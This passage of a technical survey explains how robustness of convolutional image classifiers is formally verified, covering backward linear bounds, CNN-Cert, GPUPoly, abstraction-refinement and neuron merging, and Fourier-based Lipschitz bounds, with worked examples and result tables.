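Intervals don't account for inputs shared by neighbouring neurons, which made the bound on the small network in the first section too loose. Linear bounds keep track of these shared inputs by bounding each neuron with a weighted sum of earlier values plus a constant. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes two ways to compute linear bounds. The forward method expresses every neuron in terms of the input, layer by layer. The backward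 method starts from a late neuron and replaces each layer's values with bounds in terms of the layer before, until only input pixels remain. CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, work backwards.

A strip of three pixels is enough to show one backward pass. Apply the kernel $(1, 2)$ twice, with a ReLU in between:

$$s_0 = x_0 + 2x_1, \quad s_1 = x_1 + 2x_2, \quad r_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_i), \quad y = r_0 + 2r_1$$

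Let $x_0$ lie between 2 and 4, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1. Then $s_0$ is never negative, so $r_0 = s_0$. But $s_1$ ranges from −3 to 3, so $r_1$ needs the upper line of the triangle relaxation, $r_1 \le (s_1 + 3)/2$. To find an upper bound on $y$, begin with its coefficients on $r_0$ and $r_1$, which are $(1, 2)$. Multiplying them by the slopes of the two lines, 1 and ½, gives coefficients $(1, 1)$ on $s_0$ and $s_1$, plus a constant of 3. Each of these coefficients then puts a scaled copy of the kernel at its own position, and the copies add up where they overlap:

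$$(1, 2, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (1, 3, 2)$$

So $y \le x_0 + 3x_1 + 2x_2 + 3$, which is at most 12. (Here that is also the true maximum.)

The operation that lays down overlapping copies of the kernel is a transposed convolution. In terms of the converted matrix $\tilde W$, a backward step from coefficients $a$ through a ReLU with slopes $d$ and then through a convolution is

$$a' = \tilde W^{\top} (d \odot a)$$

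where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The transposed convolution computes exactly this product without the matrix. The bounds are therefore mathematically the same as on the converted network, provided both calculations use the same lines for each ReLU. Only time and memory can improve.

When a coefficient is negative, computing an upper bound requires replacing the ReLU with a lower line instead of an upper one. The triangle has two lower sides, but the substitution can use only one line. Methods choose this line differently, and the choice affects how tight the bounds are.

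The slopes also make the coefficients vary across the image. Both layers in the example use one kernel, but the coefficients on $s_0$ and $s_1$ became equal only because one neuron was stable and the other was not. In general, each neuron in a layer needs its own set of coefficients, even when they all share a kernel. The backward pass therefore preserves local connectivity but loses most of the repetition.

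Most of the computation comes from the number of backward passes. The lines for an unstable ReLU depend on its lower and upper limits, so the verifier must bound the hidden neurons before it can bound the output. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, point out that bounding the hidden neurons therefore takes much more computation than the backpropagation used in training, which usually starts only from the last layer. A hidden convolutional layer can have tens of thousands of neurons, and the verifier may have to start a pass from every one.

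### How fast the patch grows

At each stage of a backward pass, the non-zero coefficients for one neuron fill a square patch of positions, across all channels. Müller and colleagues give the width of the patch by a recurrence. If the next layer back has a kernel of width $k$ and stride $s$, then

$$w_0 = 1, \qquad w_{m+1} = (w_m - 1)\,s + k$$

With three 3 by 3 convolutions of stride 1, a bound on one neuron in the third layer involves 9 positions (3 by 3) in the second layer, 25 (5 by 5) in the first and 49 (7 by 7) in the image.

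Suppose each of the three layers has 32 channels of 32 by 32 values. When the backward passes from the third layer reach the first, each neuron has $25 \cdot 32 = 800$ coefficients. All 32,768 neurons together have 26 million coefficients, which take 105 megabytes at four bytes each. A full matrix of coefficients would have 1.07 billion entries and take 4.3 gigabytes. This memory is needed in addition to that for the network's own weights, and the need recurs for deeper layers.

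The advantage shrinks as the patch grows. With 3 by 3 kernels and stride 1, each layer adds 2 to the patch's width, so in a 32 by 32 image a neuron near the centre depends on every pixel after 16 layers, and a neuron in a corner does after 31. The patch grows faster with larger strides. With stride 2, the widths are 3, 7, 15 and 31, so four layers almost cover the image. Max or average pooling over 2 by 2 windows doubles the width in one step.

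Each neuron in a fully connected layer depends on the whole previous layer, so connectivity is no longer local. Convolutional classifiers usually end with fully connected layers, so the final comparison between two classes starts with nonzero coefficients across the whole preceding layer. This matters little with ten classes, because there are only nine comparisons to propagate backward, and a transposed convolution can still handle each one without a matrix. Patches save the most on neurons in the early and middle convolutional layers, which are also the most numerous.

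### AI2 and CNN-Cert

When Gehr, Mirman and colleagues published *AI2* in 2018, they knew of no other sound analyser that handled convolutional networks. AI2 passes a set of images through the network layer by layer, instead of giving a solver one large formula. The set can be a box, meaning one interval per value, or a zonotope. At each ReLU, AI2 splits the set into a negative and a positive part, applies the matching linear function to each part and encloses the results in one set.

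AI2 was the first verifier to handle realistic convolutional networks, and it could do so because it over-approximates. It still defines a convolutional layer by its equivalent matrix, and Gehr and colleagues print the 9 by 16 matrix for a 2 by 2 kernel on a 4 by 4 image.

The convolutional networks tested with AI2 had four convolutional layers, two max pooling layers and three fully connected layers, and AI2 handled up to 53,000 neurons. The test allowed the brightest pixels of an image to become even brighter. On a server with 512 gigabytes of memory, AI2 finished each MNIST query within a minute and a half and each CIFAR-10 query within an hour. Once the allowed range reached 0.025 on MNIST, AI2 could not verify any images using boxes, but at 0.025 it still verified eight out of ten using zonotopes.

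CNN-Cert, later the same year, kept the linear bounds themselves in convolutional form. For each layer, it combines the positive weights of the kernel with the slopes of the upper lines and the negative weights with those of the lower lines. The result acts like a kernel whose weights change with position. For a purely convolutional network with $m$ layers, $k$ by $k$ kernels, $n$ filters (output channels) per layer and $r$ by $r$ images, Boopathy and colleagues estimate the running times as

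$$O(r^2 m^6 k^4 n^3) \quad\text{and}\quad O(r^6 m^2 n^3)$$

where the second is for the equivalent fully connected network. The two are equal when $mk = r$. With 3 by 3 kernels that happens at about nine layers for MNIST and eleven for CIFAR-10, although such formulas leave out constant factors and give only a rough idea.

The measurements tell a similar story. Fast-Lin, the main competitor, computes linear bounds on converted networks, and Boopathy and colleagues also wrote a version of it that stores the converted matrices in sparse form. A speed-up below 1 in this table means that CNN-Cert was slower:

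| Network | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert, seconds | Speed-up over Fast-Lin | Speed-up over sparse Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 3,380 | 0.06 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 5 filters | 8,680 | 2.33 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 14,560 | 13.67 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 58,240 | 422 | not given | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers, 20 filters | 76,400 | 432 | not given | 0.7 |

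CNN-Cert is faster than ordinary matrices in every available comparison, but sparse matrices are faster than CNN-Cert on the largest networks. A sparse matrix also omits the zeros, so both approaches use the same non-zero coefficients, and their relative speed depends largely on how well the software handles them. These results support the claim that a verifier should never store or multiply the zeros, but they undermine the stronger claim that it should never build the matrix, at least on the ordinary processors used in these tests.

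CNN-Cert's experiments also confirm that the convolutional form leaves the bounds unchanged. On the four-layer network with 5 filters, Fast-Lin certified an average change of 0.0406 per pixel, and so did CNN-Cert when it used the same lines for each ReLU. With a better choice of lower line, CNN-Cert reached 0.049. This improvement of about a fifth comes from the relaxation, so the converted network would allow it too. When CNN-Cert and CROWN both used the better lines on an eight-layer network, each certified 0.0237, but CNN-Cert took 18 seconds and CROWN took 208.

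For max pooling, CNN-Cert bounds the maximum directly with linear functions. On the two-input example in the previous section, its formula gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation of the ReLU rewriting. Pooling still seems to make the bounds much looser. On a LeNet-type network, an early design for reading digits, CNN-Cert certified robustness to changes of 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without it. But attacks needed larger changes to fool the version with pooling (0.1705 against 0.1240), so its lower certified figure probably reflects loose bounds more than a weaker network.

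### ImageStars and GPUPoly

ImageStars apply the same idea to sets. A star set contains every vector that equals an anchor vector plus a linear combination of generator vectors, where the multipliers satisfy given linear inequalities. In an ImageStar, the anchor and generators are multichannel images (*NNV*, 2020). A convolution is applied to each image separately, and the bias is added only to the anchor. The inequalities don't change. This step is exact and doesn't require writing the convolution as a matrix.

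The number of convolutions is one more than the number of generators, so the method suits sets that vary in only a few ways. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 colour image could change independently, an ImageStar would need 150,528 generators. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) applied the method to VGG16 and VGG19, two photograph classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each, and proved robustness for small sets of images built from a known attack. The networks were much larger than those AI2 had handled, but the sets were narrow. Even on these sets, ImageStars were little faster than polytopes, the more general sets used for comparison, with similar times in all but two cases.

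GPUPoly, the verifier of Müller and colleagues, computes DeepPoly's bounds on a graphics processor. Their processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, which limits the computation. To guard against rounding errors, GPUPoly stores each coefficient as a small interval, which doubles the memory needed. In the three-layer example above, full matrices for both the upper and lower bounds would then take about 17 gigabytes, and patches about 420 megabytes.

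Müller and colleagues call the neurons in a patch a dependence set. They store its coefficients in a small matrix without the surrounding zeros and propagate each neuron's bound backward with its own transposed convolution. The earlier CPU version of DeepPoly already skipped zeros by storing the position of every coefficient, but they argue that this format suits GPUs poorly because GPUs are fast when they perform the same operation on regular blocks of numbers. For skip connections, GPUPoly propagates the bound backward through both branches and adds the coefficients where the branches meet.

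| Network | Neurons | Training | Largest pixel change | Verified | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvSuper | 88,000 | Ordinary | 8/255 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 230,000 | For provable robustness | 8/255 | 2,838 of 4,615 | 4.5 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | Against attacks | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | For provable robustness | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 17 ms |
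| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 967,000 | For provable robustness | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

The two ResNet18 rows show that training affects running time far more than size does. Training for provable robustness leaves few unstable neurons, and GPUPoly skips the backward pass for any neuron that simple intervals already show to be stable. The time of 34.5 milliseconds for nearly a million neurons therefore comes from a network trained to be easy to verify. It is also weak evidence about patches, because most of them would grow to cover the whole image in a network 34 layers deep.

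For the same reason, the speed-up over DeepPoly is hard to attribute to any one change. GPUPoly cut the median time on ConvLarge from 309 seconds to 4.5 milliseconds, but it changed the hardware and added the early stopping as well as the patches. Both tools verified the same number of images. A faster method that relies partly on intervals verified none of the 9,901 ConvSuper images.

### Verifiers in 2025

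In 2020 tests by Müller and colleagues, full CROWN on a graphics processor ran out of memory on most of the networks. That implementation came from *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which extended linear bounds from simple stacks of layers to networks of any shape. The paper's library, auto_LiRPA, has since gained a "patches" mode, which stores each neuron's coefficients as a patch, as described above. α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, uses this library to compute its bounds, so it no longer has to treat a convolution as a full matrix.

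Newer methods still build on backward linear bounds. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), for example, aims to tighten them with ideas from semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation that is more precise but takes more computation. This work addresses the relaxation of the ReLUs, which limits precision whether or not the tool converts the convolutions.

Some tools still use explicit matrices. Zhang and Xu's verifier, described in the previous section, converts its networks to fully connected form, and so does the code in *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) for 32 by 32 images. For larger images, the paper recommends using the convolution and its transpose instead.

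The convolutional form does not tighten any single bound, but it can help a tool prove more properties. *Fast and Complete* (2020) uses backward linear bounds inside a complete verifier, which needs new bounds after every case split. A tool that computes bounds faster gets through more cases before its time limit, and one that needs less memory can process more cases at once. The tool can then prove some properties for which it would have timed out on the converted network.

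## Removing and merging neurons in convolutional networks

Faster bound propagation leaves the number of neurons unchanged, and a complete verifier may still have to split cases on every unstable one. Ostrovsky and colleagues instead use the structure of convolutional networks to shrink the network before the solver starts. Their tool, CNN-Abs, first tries to prove the property on a small over-approximation of the network and enlarges it only if the attempt fails. This technique, called abstraction and refinement, has a long history in formal verification.

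### Cutting edges and pruning

CNN-Abs works as follows:

1. Choose some hidden neurons and compute a lower and an upper limit for each by bound propagation.
2. Delete the incoming edges of these neurons. Each one becomes an extra input that can take any value between its limits.
3. Delete every hidden neuron that no longer has a path to the output.
4. Run an ordinary verifier for fully connected networks on what remains. If it proves the property, the property also holds for the original network.
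5. If the verifier finds a counterexample, drop the values of the extra inputs and run the original network on the rest. If the output is unwanted, the counterexample is real.
6. If not, the counterexample is spurious. Restore the incoming edges of one or more of the cut neurons, along with the earlier neurons they depend on, and go back to step 4.

Ostrovsky and colleagues illustrate the cut on a network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons that both equal $x$, and an output $y$ that is always 0. These weights behave that way:

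$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_1 = h_0, \qquad y = h_1 - x$$

Cutting the edge into $h_1$ leaves $h_0$ without a path to the output, so step 3 deletes it. Now $h_1$ is a separate input between −1 and 1, and $y$ can be anything from −2 to 2. If the query asks whether $y$ can reach 5, the smaller network already rules it out. If the query asks whether $y$ can reach 1, the verifier may return $h_1 = 1$ and $x = -1$, which give $y = 2$. The original network outputs 0 for $x = -1$, so this counterexample is spurious and the tool has to restore $h_0$. (The paper gives $x = 1$ here, probably by a slip, since $h_1 = 1$ is the correct value for that input and leads to an output of 0.)

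The method is sound because the smaller network can reproduce every output of the original. On any allowed input, each removed neuron takes a value within its bounds, and giving the smaller network that input and those values produces the same output. So if the smaller network has no unwanted output, neither does the original.

The loop also terminates, because each refinement restores at least one neuron and after finitely many rounds only the original network is left. A complete verifier can settle the query on that network, so the whole procedure is complete, given enough time.

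### Why the method suits convolution

CNN-Abs first cuts every neuron in the deepest convolutional or pooling layer that has no fully connected layer before it. In the smallest test network, this is a pooling layer with 36 outputs. Ostrovsky and colleagues count 2,719 neurons in that network, including the pixels and treating the values before and after each ReLU as separate neurons. After the cut, only 126 of these neurons still affect the output, and they include 40 ReLUs.

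Local windows limit how many neurons the tool has to bring back when it restores a pooled value. Each of the 36 pooled values depends on a 2 by 2 window of the convolutional layer before it, which in turn depends on 3 by 3 values of the first pooling layer, 6 by 6 of the first convolutional layer and 8 by 8 pixels. Restoring one pooled value brings back 89 of the 1,809 hidden neurons before the cut. If those layers were fully connected, it would bring back all 1,809.

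Ostrovsky and colleagues note that their method also applies to fully connected networks, but they expect it to prune almost nothing in them. That expectation is correct when the tool cuts only part of a layer. But cutting a whole layer disconnects all earlier layers from the output in any feedforward network without skip connections.

To decide which neuron to restore first, CNN-Abs gives each one a score. Ostrovsky and colleagues tried five scores:

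- how close the neuron is to the centre of the image
- its average value over the test set
- its value on the image in the query
- its average value over test images with the same label as that image
- the length of the vector formed by its averages for each class

Of 100 queries, 77 were solved with the score based on images with the same label, 75 with each of the other four scores, and 73 with a random order. The choice therefore makes little difference, and it never affects soundness.

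### A tighter bound for max pooling

Loose limits on the cut neurons lead to spurious counterexamples. CNN-Abs computes these limits by linear programming, and Ostrovsky and colleagues improve the linear limits on max pooling. Let $b = \max(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where each $a_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. Let $u_f$ and $u_s$ be the largest and second largest upper limits, $l_{max}$ the largest lower limit, and $u_{min}$ the smallest upper limit that is at least $l_{max}$. If $u_s < l_{max}$, then $b$ is simply $a_f$. Otherwise $b \ge a_i$ for every $i$, and

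$$b \le \lambda + \sum_{i} \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i - \lambda)}{u_i - l_i}(a_i - l_i) \quad\text{for } \lambda = l_{max} \text{ and } \lambda = u_{min}$$

To prove this formula, suppose $a_M$ is the largest input. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping every term except the one for $a_M$ can only lower the right-hand side. The remaining expression is a straight line in $a_M$ that goes from $\lambda$ at $a_M = l_M$ to $u_M$ at $a_M = u_M$. Both choices of $\lambda$ lie between $l_M$ and $u_M$, so the line never falls below $a_M$.

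CNN-Abs also uses the direct limit given earlier, which *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* later used as its only upper limit. Using several limits together is tighter than using one. In the earlier example, with $x_1$ between 0 and 2 and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, the upper limits $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1/2 + 1$ are together exact at all four corners of the input range. The triangle relaxation's limit, $(2x_1 + x_2 + 2)/3$, is a weighted average of the two, so it is never lower than both.

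Ostrovsky and colleagues prove that, for windows of any size, their limits are at least as tight as those of the earlier tools Planet, DeepPoly and CNN-Cert combined. A linear programming solver can use all the limits at once, but a backward pass can substitute only one of them for each maximum.

### Results against plain Marabou

The experiments compare CNN-Abs with Marabou, the complete verifier that it runs in step 4. Ostrovsky and colleagues trained three MNIST networks. Networks A and B have two convolutional blocks each, and C has three. The accuracies of A, B and C are 93.7%, 96.2% and 86.6%. Each query tests whether small pixel changes can make the class with the second highest score overtake the predicted one. The experiments used 100 images for each combination of network and pixel change. The time limit was one hour per query, and 800 seconds for each attempt on a reduced network.

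| Network | Neurons | Largest pixel change | Solved, Marabou | Solved, CNN-Abs | Median seconds, Marabou | Median seconds, CNN-Abs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,719 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2,719 | 0.02 | 87 | 94 | 81 | 49 |
| A | 2,719 | 0.03 | 71 | 87 | 94 | 56 |
| B | 4,564 | 0.01 | 96 | 97 | 139 | 95 |
| B | 4,564 | 0.02 | 51 | 67 | 262 | 137 |
| B | 4,564 | 0.03 | 9 | 22 | 357 | 185 |
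| C | 4,636 | 0.01 | 76 | 79 | 233 | 110 |
| C | 4,636 | 0.02 | 15 | 22 | 694 | 334 |
| C | 4,636 | 0.03 | 1 | 5 | 893 | 458 |

CNN-Abs solved 573 of the 900 queries, 13% more than the 506 that Marabou solved. On the queries that both solved, CNN-Abs reduced the average runtime by 15.7% and the median by 24.6%. The improvement is modest, and 95 of the 100 hardest queries remained unsolved on a network with fewer than 5,000 neurons.

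The gain comes almost entirely from proofs. Of the 526 properties that CNN-Abs proved, 147 followed from the initial linear program and 349 from the network with the whole layer removed. Proving 17 more required restoring some neurons, and the last 13 required the full network. Counterexamples were harder to find on a reduced network, and 33 of the 47 appeared only after CNN-Abs had restored every neuron. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that slow, gradual refinement is ineffective.

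These counts also suggest that local windows explain little of the gain. The windows save neurons only when the tool has restored part of a layer, and just 22 of the 573 answers came at that stage. Most proofs needed only limits on a few pooled values (36, 72 and 8 in the three networks) and an exact check of the 40 ReLUs after them. Cutting a fully connected network at an equally narrow layer would also have removed everything before that layer. The experiments do not separate the effect of the cut from that of the better pooling limits.

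### Merging neurons with similar values

Merging removes individual neurons without disconnecting all the layers before them. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, developed a way to merge neurons in fully connected networks by comparing their weights. They first split each hidden neuron into up to four copies. In each copy, all outgoing weights have the same sign, and raising the copy's value either always raises the network's output or always lowers it. Two neurons of the same kind can then merge safely. For example, if both have positive outgoing weights and raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. When its inputs are never negative, as after a ReLU, its value is at least as large as either original's. Repeated merging can shrink every hidden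 layer to four neurons.

This rule works poorly for convolution. Two neurons at distant positions take input from windows that don't overlap, so each has zero weights on the other's inputs. The merged neuron would take input from both windows and keep only the positive weights, so its value could be far larger than that of either original neuron.

Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, compare the values that neurons can take on the query's inputs instead of their weights. Their method first computes an interval $[l_i, u_i]$ for each neuron in a layer. It then collects neurons in "merge buckets". A bucket with centre $c$ and tolerance $\delta$ contains the neurons whose whole interval lies between $c - \delta$ and $c + \delta$. The method deletes the neurons in a bucket $B$ and adds everything they could have contributed to the bias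 of the next layer, which becomes

$$\hat b = b + \sum_{i \in B} W_i\,[l_i, u_i]$$

where $W_i$ is the column of the next layer's weight matrix that belongs to neuron $i$. The new bias is an interval, and a verifier can treat it as an extra bounded input, much like a cut neuron in CNN-Abs. The reduction is sound because the interval includes every value that the deleted neurons could have added.

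For example, suppose $r_1$ lies between 0.50 and 0.52, $r_2$ between 0.49 and 0.51, and $r_3$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and the next layer computes $2r_1 - r_2 + r_3$. Merging $r_1$ and $r_2$ replaces $2r_1 - r_2$ with the interval $[0.49, 0.55]$, leaving $r_3 + [0.49, 0.55]$. But if $r_2$ always equals $r_1 - 0.01$, then $2r_1 - r_2$ lies between 0.51 and 0.53. The merged interval is three times as wide because merging discards the fact that the two neurons rise and fall together.

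The formula uses each neuron's own interval, so the error depends only on how much each merged neuron can vary and on its outgoing weights, not on whether the neurons resemble each other. Buckets keep the error small because a neuron fits into a narrow bucket only if its value barely changes.

### Superpixels

Images often contain many pixels of nearly the same colour, such as those in a patch of sky or the background of a road sign. Because a convolution applies one kernel everywhere, similar patches also give similar outputs in the next layer. Ladner and Althoff describe merging these similar values as compressing the image into "superpixels", groups of pixels that share one value plus an error bound. Their example is a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck in which every pixel may change by 0.01. Its 3,072 colour values fit into 21 buckets, which reduces the number of distinct colours from 983 to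 178.

Merging works only if the buckets match the colours in the image. Ladner and Althoff tried fixed buckets at the values where an activation function levels off, such as 0 and 1 for the sigmoid. On a convolutional network, these fixed buckets merged almost no neurons, while buckets centred on the neurons' own intervals greatly reduced the number of neurons. On one MNIST network, compressing the image first left an average of 28 of the 784 inputs and reduced the computation time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds. On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional layers each, the method kept about 10% of the neurons on average.

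Nearly every removal loosens the bounds, though deleting a ReLU neuron that is always inactive does not, because it contributes nothing. On a fully connected sigmoid network, every image that could be verified with the original network could still be verified with 42% of the neurons, but only 69% of those images could be verified with 24%. Looser bounds can also result in fewer neurons being removed. On a ReLU network, increasing the tolerance tenfold left 31% of the neurons instead of 28%, because looser bounds in the early layers widened the intervals in later ones. Ladner and Althoff criticise an earlier method that shrinks the ACAS Xu aircraft networks to ten neurons, because its output sets have a radius of up to $10^{17}$ and cannot prove anything useful.

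To limit this loss, the method starts with a very small network and increases the share of neurons it keeps until the proof succeeds or the original network is restored. This is also a form of refinement, but it isn't guided by counterexamples. A reduced network remains valid for any subset of the inputs it was built for, so a verifier that splits the input set can reuse it.

### Removing neurons with little influence

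Zhang and Xu use the same interval bias but choose the neurons directly by the error they cause. For neuron $j$ with interval $[\alpha_j, \beta_j]$, they compute

$$e_j = (\beta_j - \alpha_j)\sum_i |W_{ij}|$$

where $W$ is the next layer's weight matrix. They remove the neuron if $e_j$ is at most a chosen threshold $\rho$. In the example above, the scores are 0.04 for $r_1$, 0.02 for $r_2$ and 0.8 for $r_3$, so a threshold of 0.05 removes the first two.

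The score $e_j$ equals the total width that removing neuron $j$ adds to the next layer's biases. Removing $n$ neurons therefore adds at most $\rho n$ in total, and no other choice of $n$ neurons from the layer would add less. The guarantee covers only the next layer, and later weights can enlarge the error.

Zhang and Xu applied the rule to the converted CIFAR-10 network described earlier, with every pixel free to change by up to 0.001 or 0.01:

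| Layer | Original neurons | Left at 0.001 | Left at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 2,613 | 2,752 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 251 | 513 |
| 3 | 16,384 | 115 | 114 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 176 | 113 |
| 5 | 512 | 56 | 51 |
| 6 | 512 | 84 | 269 |

In total, about 5% of the neurons remain at the smaller change and 6% at the larger one. Zhang and Xu describe this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but the last layer keeps 16% of its neurons at the smaller change and 53% at the larger one. The sizes are weak evidence of precision, because a high enough threshold would remove every neuron. Zhang and Xu do not separate the always inactive neurons, whose removal is exact, from those whose removal adds error.

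### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) extends neuron merging from yes-or-no queries to explaining a classifier's decisions. It finds a set of pixels that guarantees the label while the other pixels vary within given limits. Finding a minimal set takes one verification query per pixel, and each query is faster on a smaller network. Any set that is sufficient for the reduced network is also sufficient for the original, but it may be larger than necessary. Refining the reduced network allows the set to shrink. In experiments, this method produced much smaller explanations than existing verification-based methods, and in less time.

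Merging also adds a step in which a programming error could invalidate a proof. Some verifiers output a proof that an independent program can check, but they do not support reduced networks. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a proof in two parts, one showing that the reduced network has the property and the other that the reduced network over-approximates the original. They expect such proofs to be smaller because the network is smaller, but leave the evaluation to future work.

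*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) merges neurons whose outputs are similar on a batch of test points, to speed up optimisation problems that contain a network. Similarity on those points does not bound the error on other inputs, so a property proved for the merged network may not hold for the original.

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) keeps all the neurons and refines the case splits instead. When the relaxed problem produces a spurious counterexample, the method uses it to find where the relaxation is wrong and splits there. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the method needed fewer cases and less time than established ways of choosing splits.

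## What shared weights offer a verifier

Besides the small windows of a convolutional layer, a verifier might use the kernel that all positions share. It would save a great deal of work if it could bound one position and reuse the result at all the others, but it rarely can in a local robustness proof because the inputs differ between positions.

### Two positions of one kernel

The example below is a derivation from the formulas for interval bounds and the triangle relaxation, not a published result. Take a strip of three pixels with values 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, and let each pixel change by up to 0.2. Apply the kernel $(1, -1)$ at both positions and add the results after a ReLU:

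$$s_0 = x_0 - x_1, \qquad s_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(s_0) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_1)$$

Before the ReLU, sharing does help. Both intervals have radius $0.2 \cdot (1 + 1) = 0.4$, so the verifier needs to compute the radius only once. But the centres are 0.1 and −0.3, which gives $[-0.3, 0.5]$ for $s_0$ and $[-0.7, 0.1]$ for $s_1$. Both neurons are unstable, and their triangles have different upper lines:

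$$r_0 \le 0.625\,(s_0 + 0.3), \qquad r_1 \le 0.125\,(s_1 + 0.7)$$

After the ReLU, the intervals also have different widths, 0.5 and 0.1. The next layer applies one kernel at every position too, but its input ranges now differ between positions, so the verifier must solve a separate bounding problem at each one.

A verifier could force the two positions to match by giving both neurons the interval $[-0.7, 0.5]$, which contains both of their actual intervals. This is sound but only proves that $y \le 0.67$. Using a separate line for each neuron gives 0.55, and adding the upper limits of the two ReLUs gives 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5. Forced sharing therefore does worse here than plain intervals, and in a real image the common interval would have to cover every position in a channel. The exception is an area of uniform colour, where neighbouring positions have the same bounds. Ladner and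 Althoff exploit this with superpixels.

### Bounds that hold for every image

Sharing is more useful when a bound has to hold for all images at once, because every position then has the same range of possible inputs. The usual bound of this kind is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that

$$\|N(u) - N(u')\| \le L\,\|u - u'\| \quad \text{for all inputs } u \text{ and } u'$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length. It limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input.

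For a layer without its activation function, the smallest valid $L$ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, also called its spectral norm. This is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid $L$ for a plain stack of layers. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this product the "trivial bound". Finding the smallest valid $L$ for a whole network is NP-hard.

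### Singular values from a Fourier transform

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) gives a way to compute all the singular values of a convolution without decomposing its full matrix. The method assumes a circular convolution, in which a kernel that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge.

Take a ring of four pixels and the kernel that computes $y_j = x_j + 2x_{j-1}$. Its matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous one shifted by one place:

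$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&2\\ 2&1&0&0\\ 0&2&1&0\\ 0&0&2&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A constant strip $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(3, 3, 3, 3)$, and an alternating strip $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ becomes $(-1, 1, -1, 1)$. Both keep their shape and only change by a factor, 3 and −1. The same is true of every wave that fits the ring. Shifting a wave by one pixel multiplies it by a fixed complex number $\omega^{-u}$, where $\omega = e^{2\pi i/4} = i$ and $u$ is the number of cycles around the ring, so the convolution multiplies it by

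$$1 + 2\omega^{-u}, \qquad u = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

These four numbers are the Fourier transform of the kernel. Because the waves are perpendicular, the magnitudes of the numbers are the singular values: 3, $\sqrt5$, 1 and $\sqrt5$. The largest, 3, is the spectral norm.

An image with one channel needs a two-dimensional transform instead. With $m$ input and $m$ output channels, each frequency has an $m$ by $m$ matrix of Fourier coefficients, and the layer's singular values are those of all these matrices combined. For 32 channels of 32 by 32 values, that means 1,024 matrices of size 32 by 32 instead of one of size 32,768 by 32,768. For $n$ by $n$ images, Sedghi and colleagues give the running time as $O(n^2m^2(m + \log n))$ with the small matrices and $O(n^6m^3)$ with the full matrix. In their tests on 64 by 64 images with 11 by 11 kernels, the full-matrix method did not finish in a reasonable time.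 *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) uses a related method, local Fourier analysis, to reduce the time further, to linear.

Sedghi and colleagues clipped the singular values of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network every 100 training steps. Their goal was better training rather than verification, and the test error fell from 6.2% to 5.3% at the best setting. Without clipping, the spectral norms of the network's convolutions were between 2.5 and 2.8. In a plain stack of 32 layers, norms of 2.5 would multiply to about $5 \times 10^{12}$, which is too large to be a useful bound.

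### Zero padding and stride

Most convolutions pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. Treating them as circular is a good approximation for large images, but a proof needs an upper bound, and the circular norm can be too low. For example, the convolution $y_j = x_j - x_{j-1}$ on a ring of three pixels has spectral norm $\sqrt3 \approx 1.73$. With zero padding, it maps $(4, -5, 2)$ to $(4, -9, 7)$, which is about 1.80 times as long, so a verifier that used 1.73 as its bound would be unsound.

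The circular norm is too low because this kernel amplifies alternating patterns the most, and these do not fit on a ring with an odd number of pixels. With one zero pixel added, the ring produces all three zero-padded outputs plus one extra, so its norm of 2 is an upper bound on the zero-padded norm. In general, adding k − 1 zero pixels is enough for a kernel of width k.

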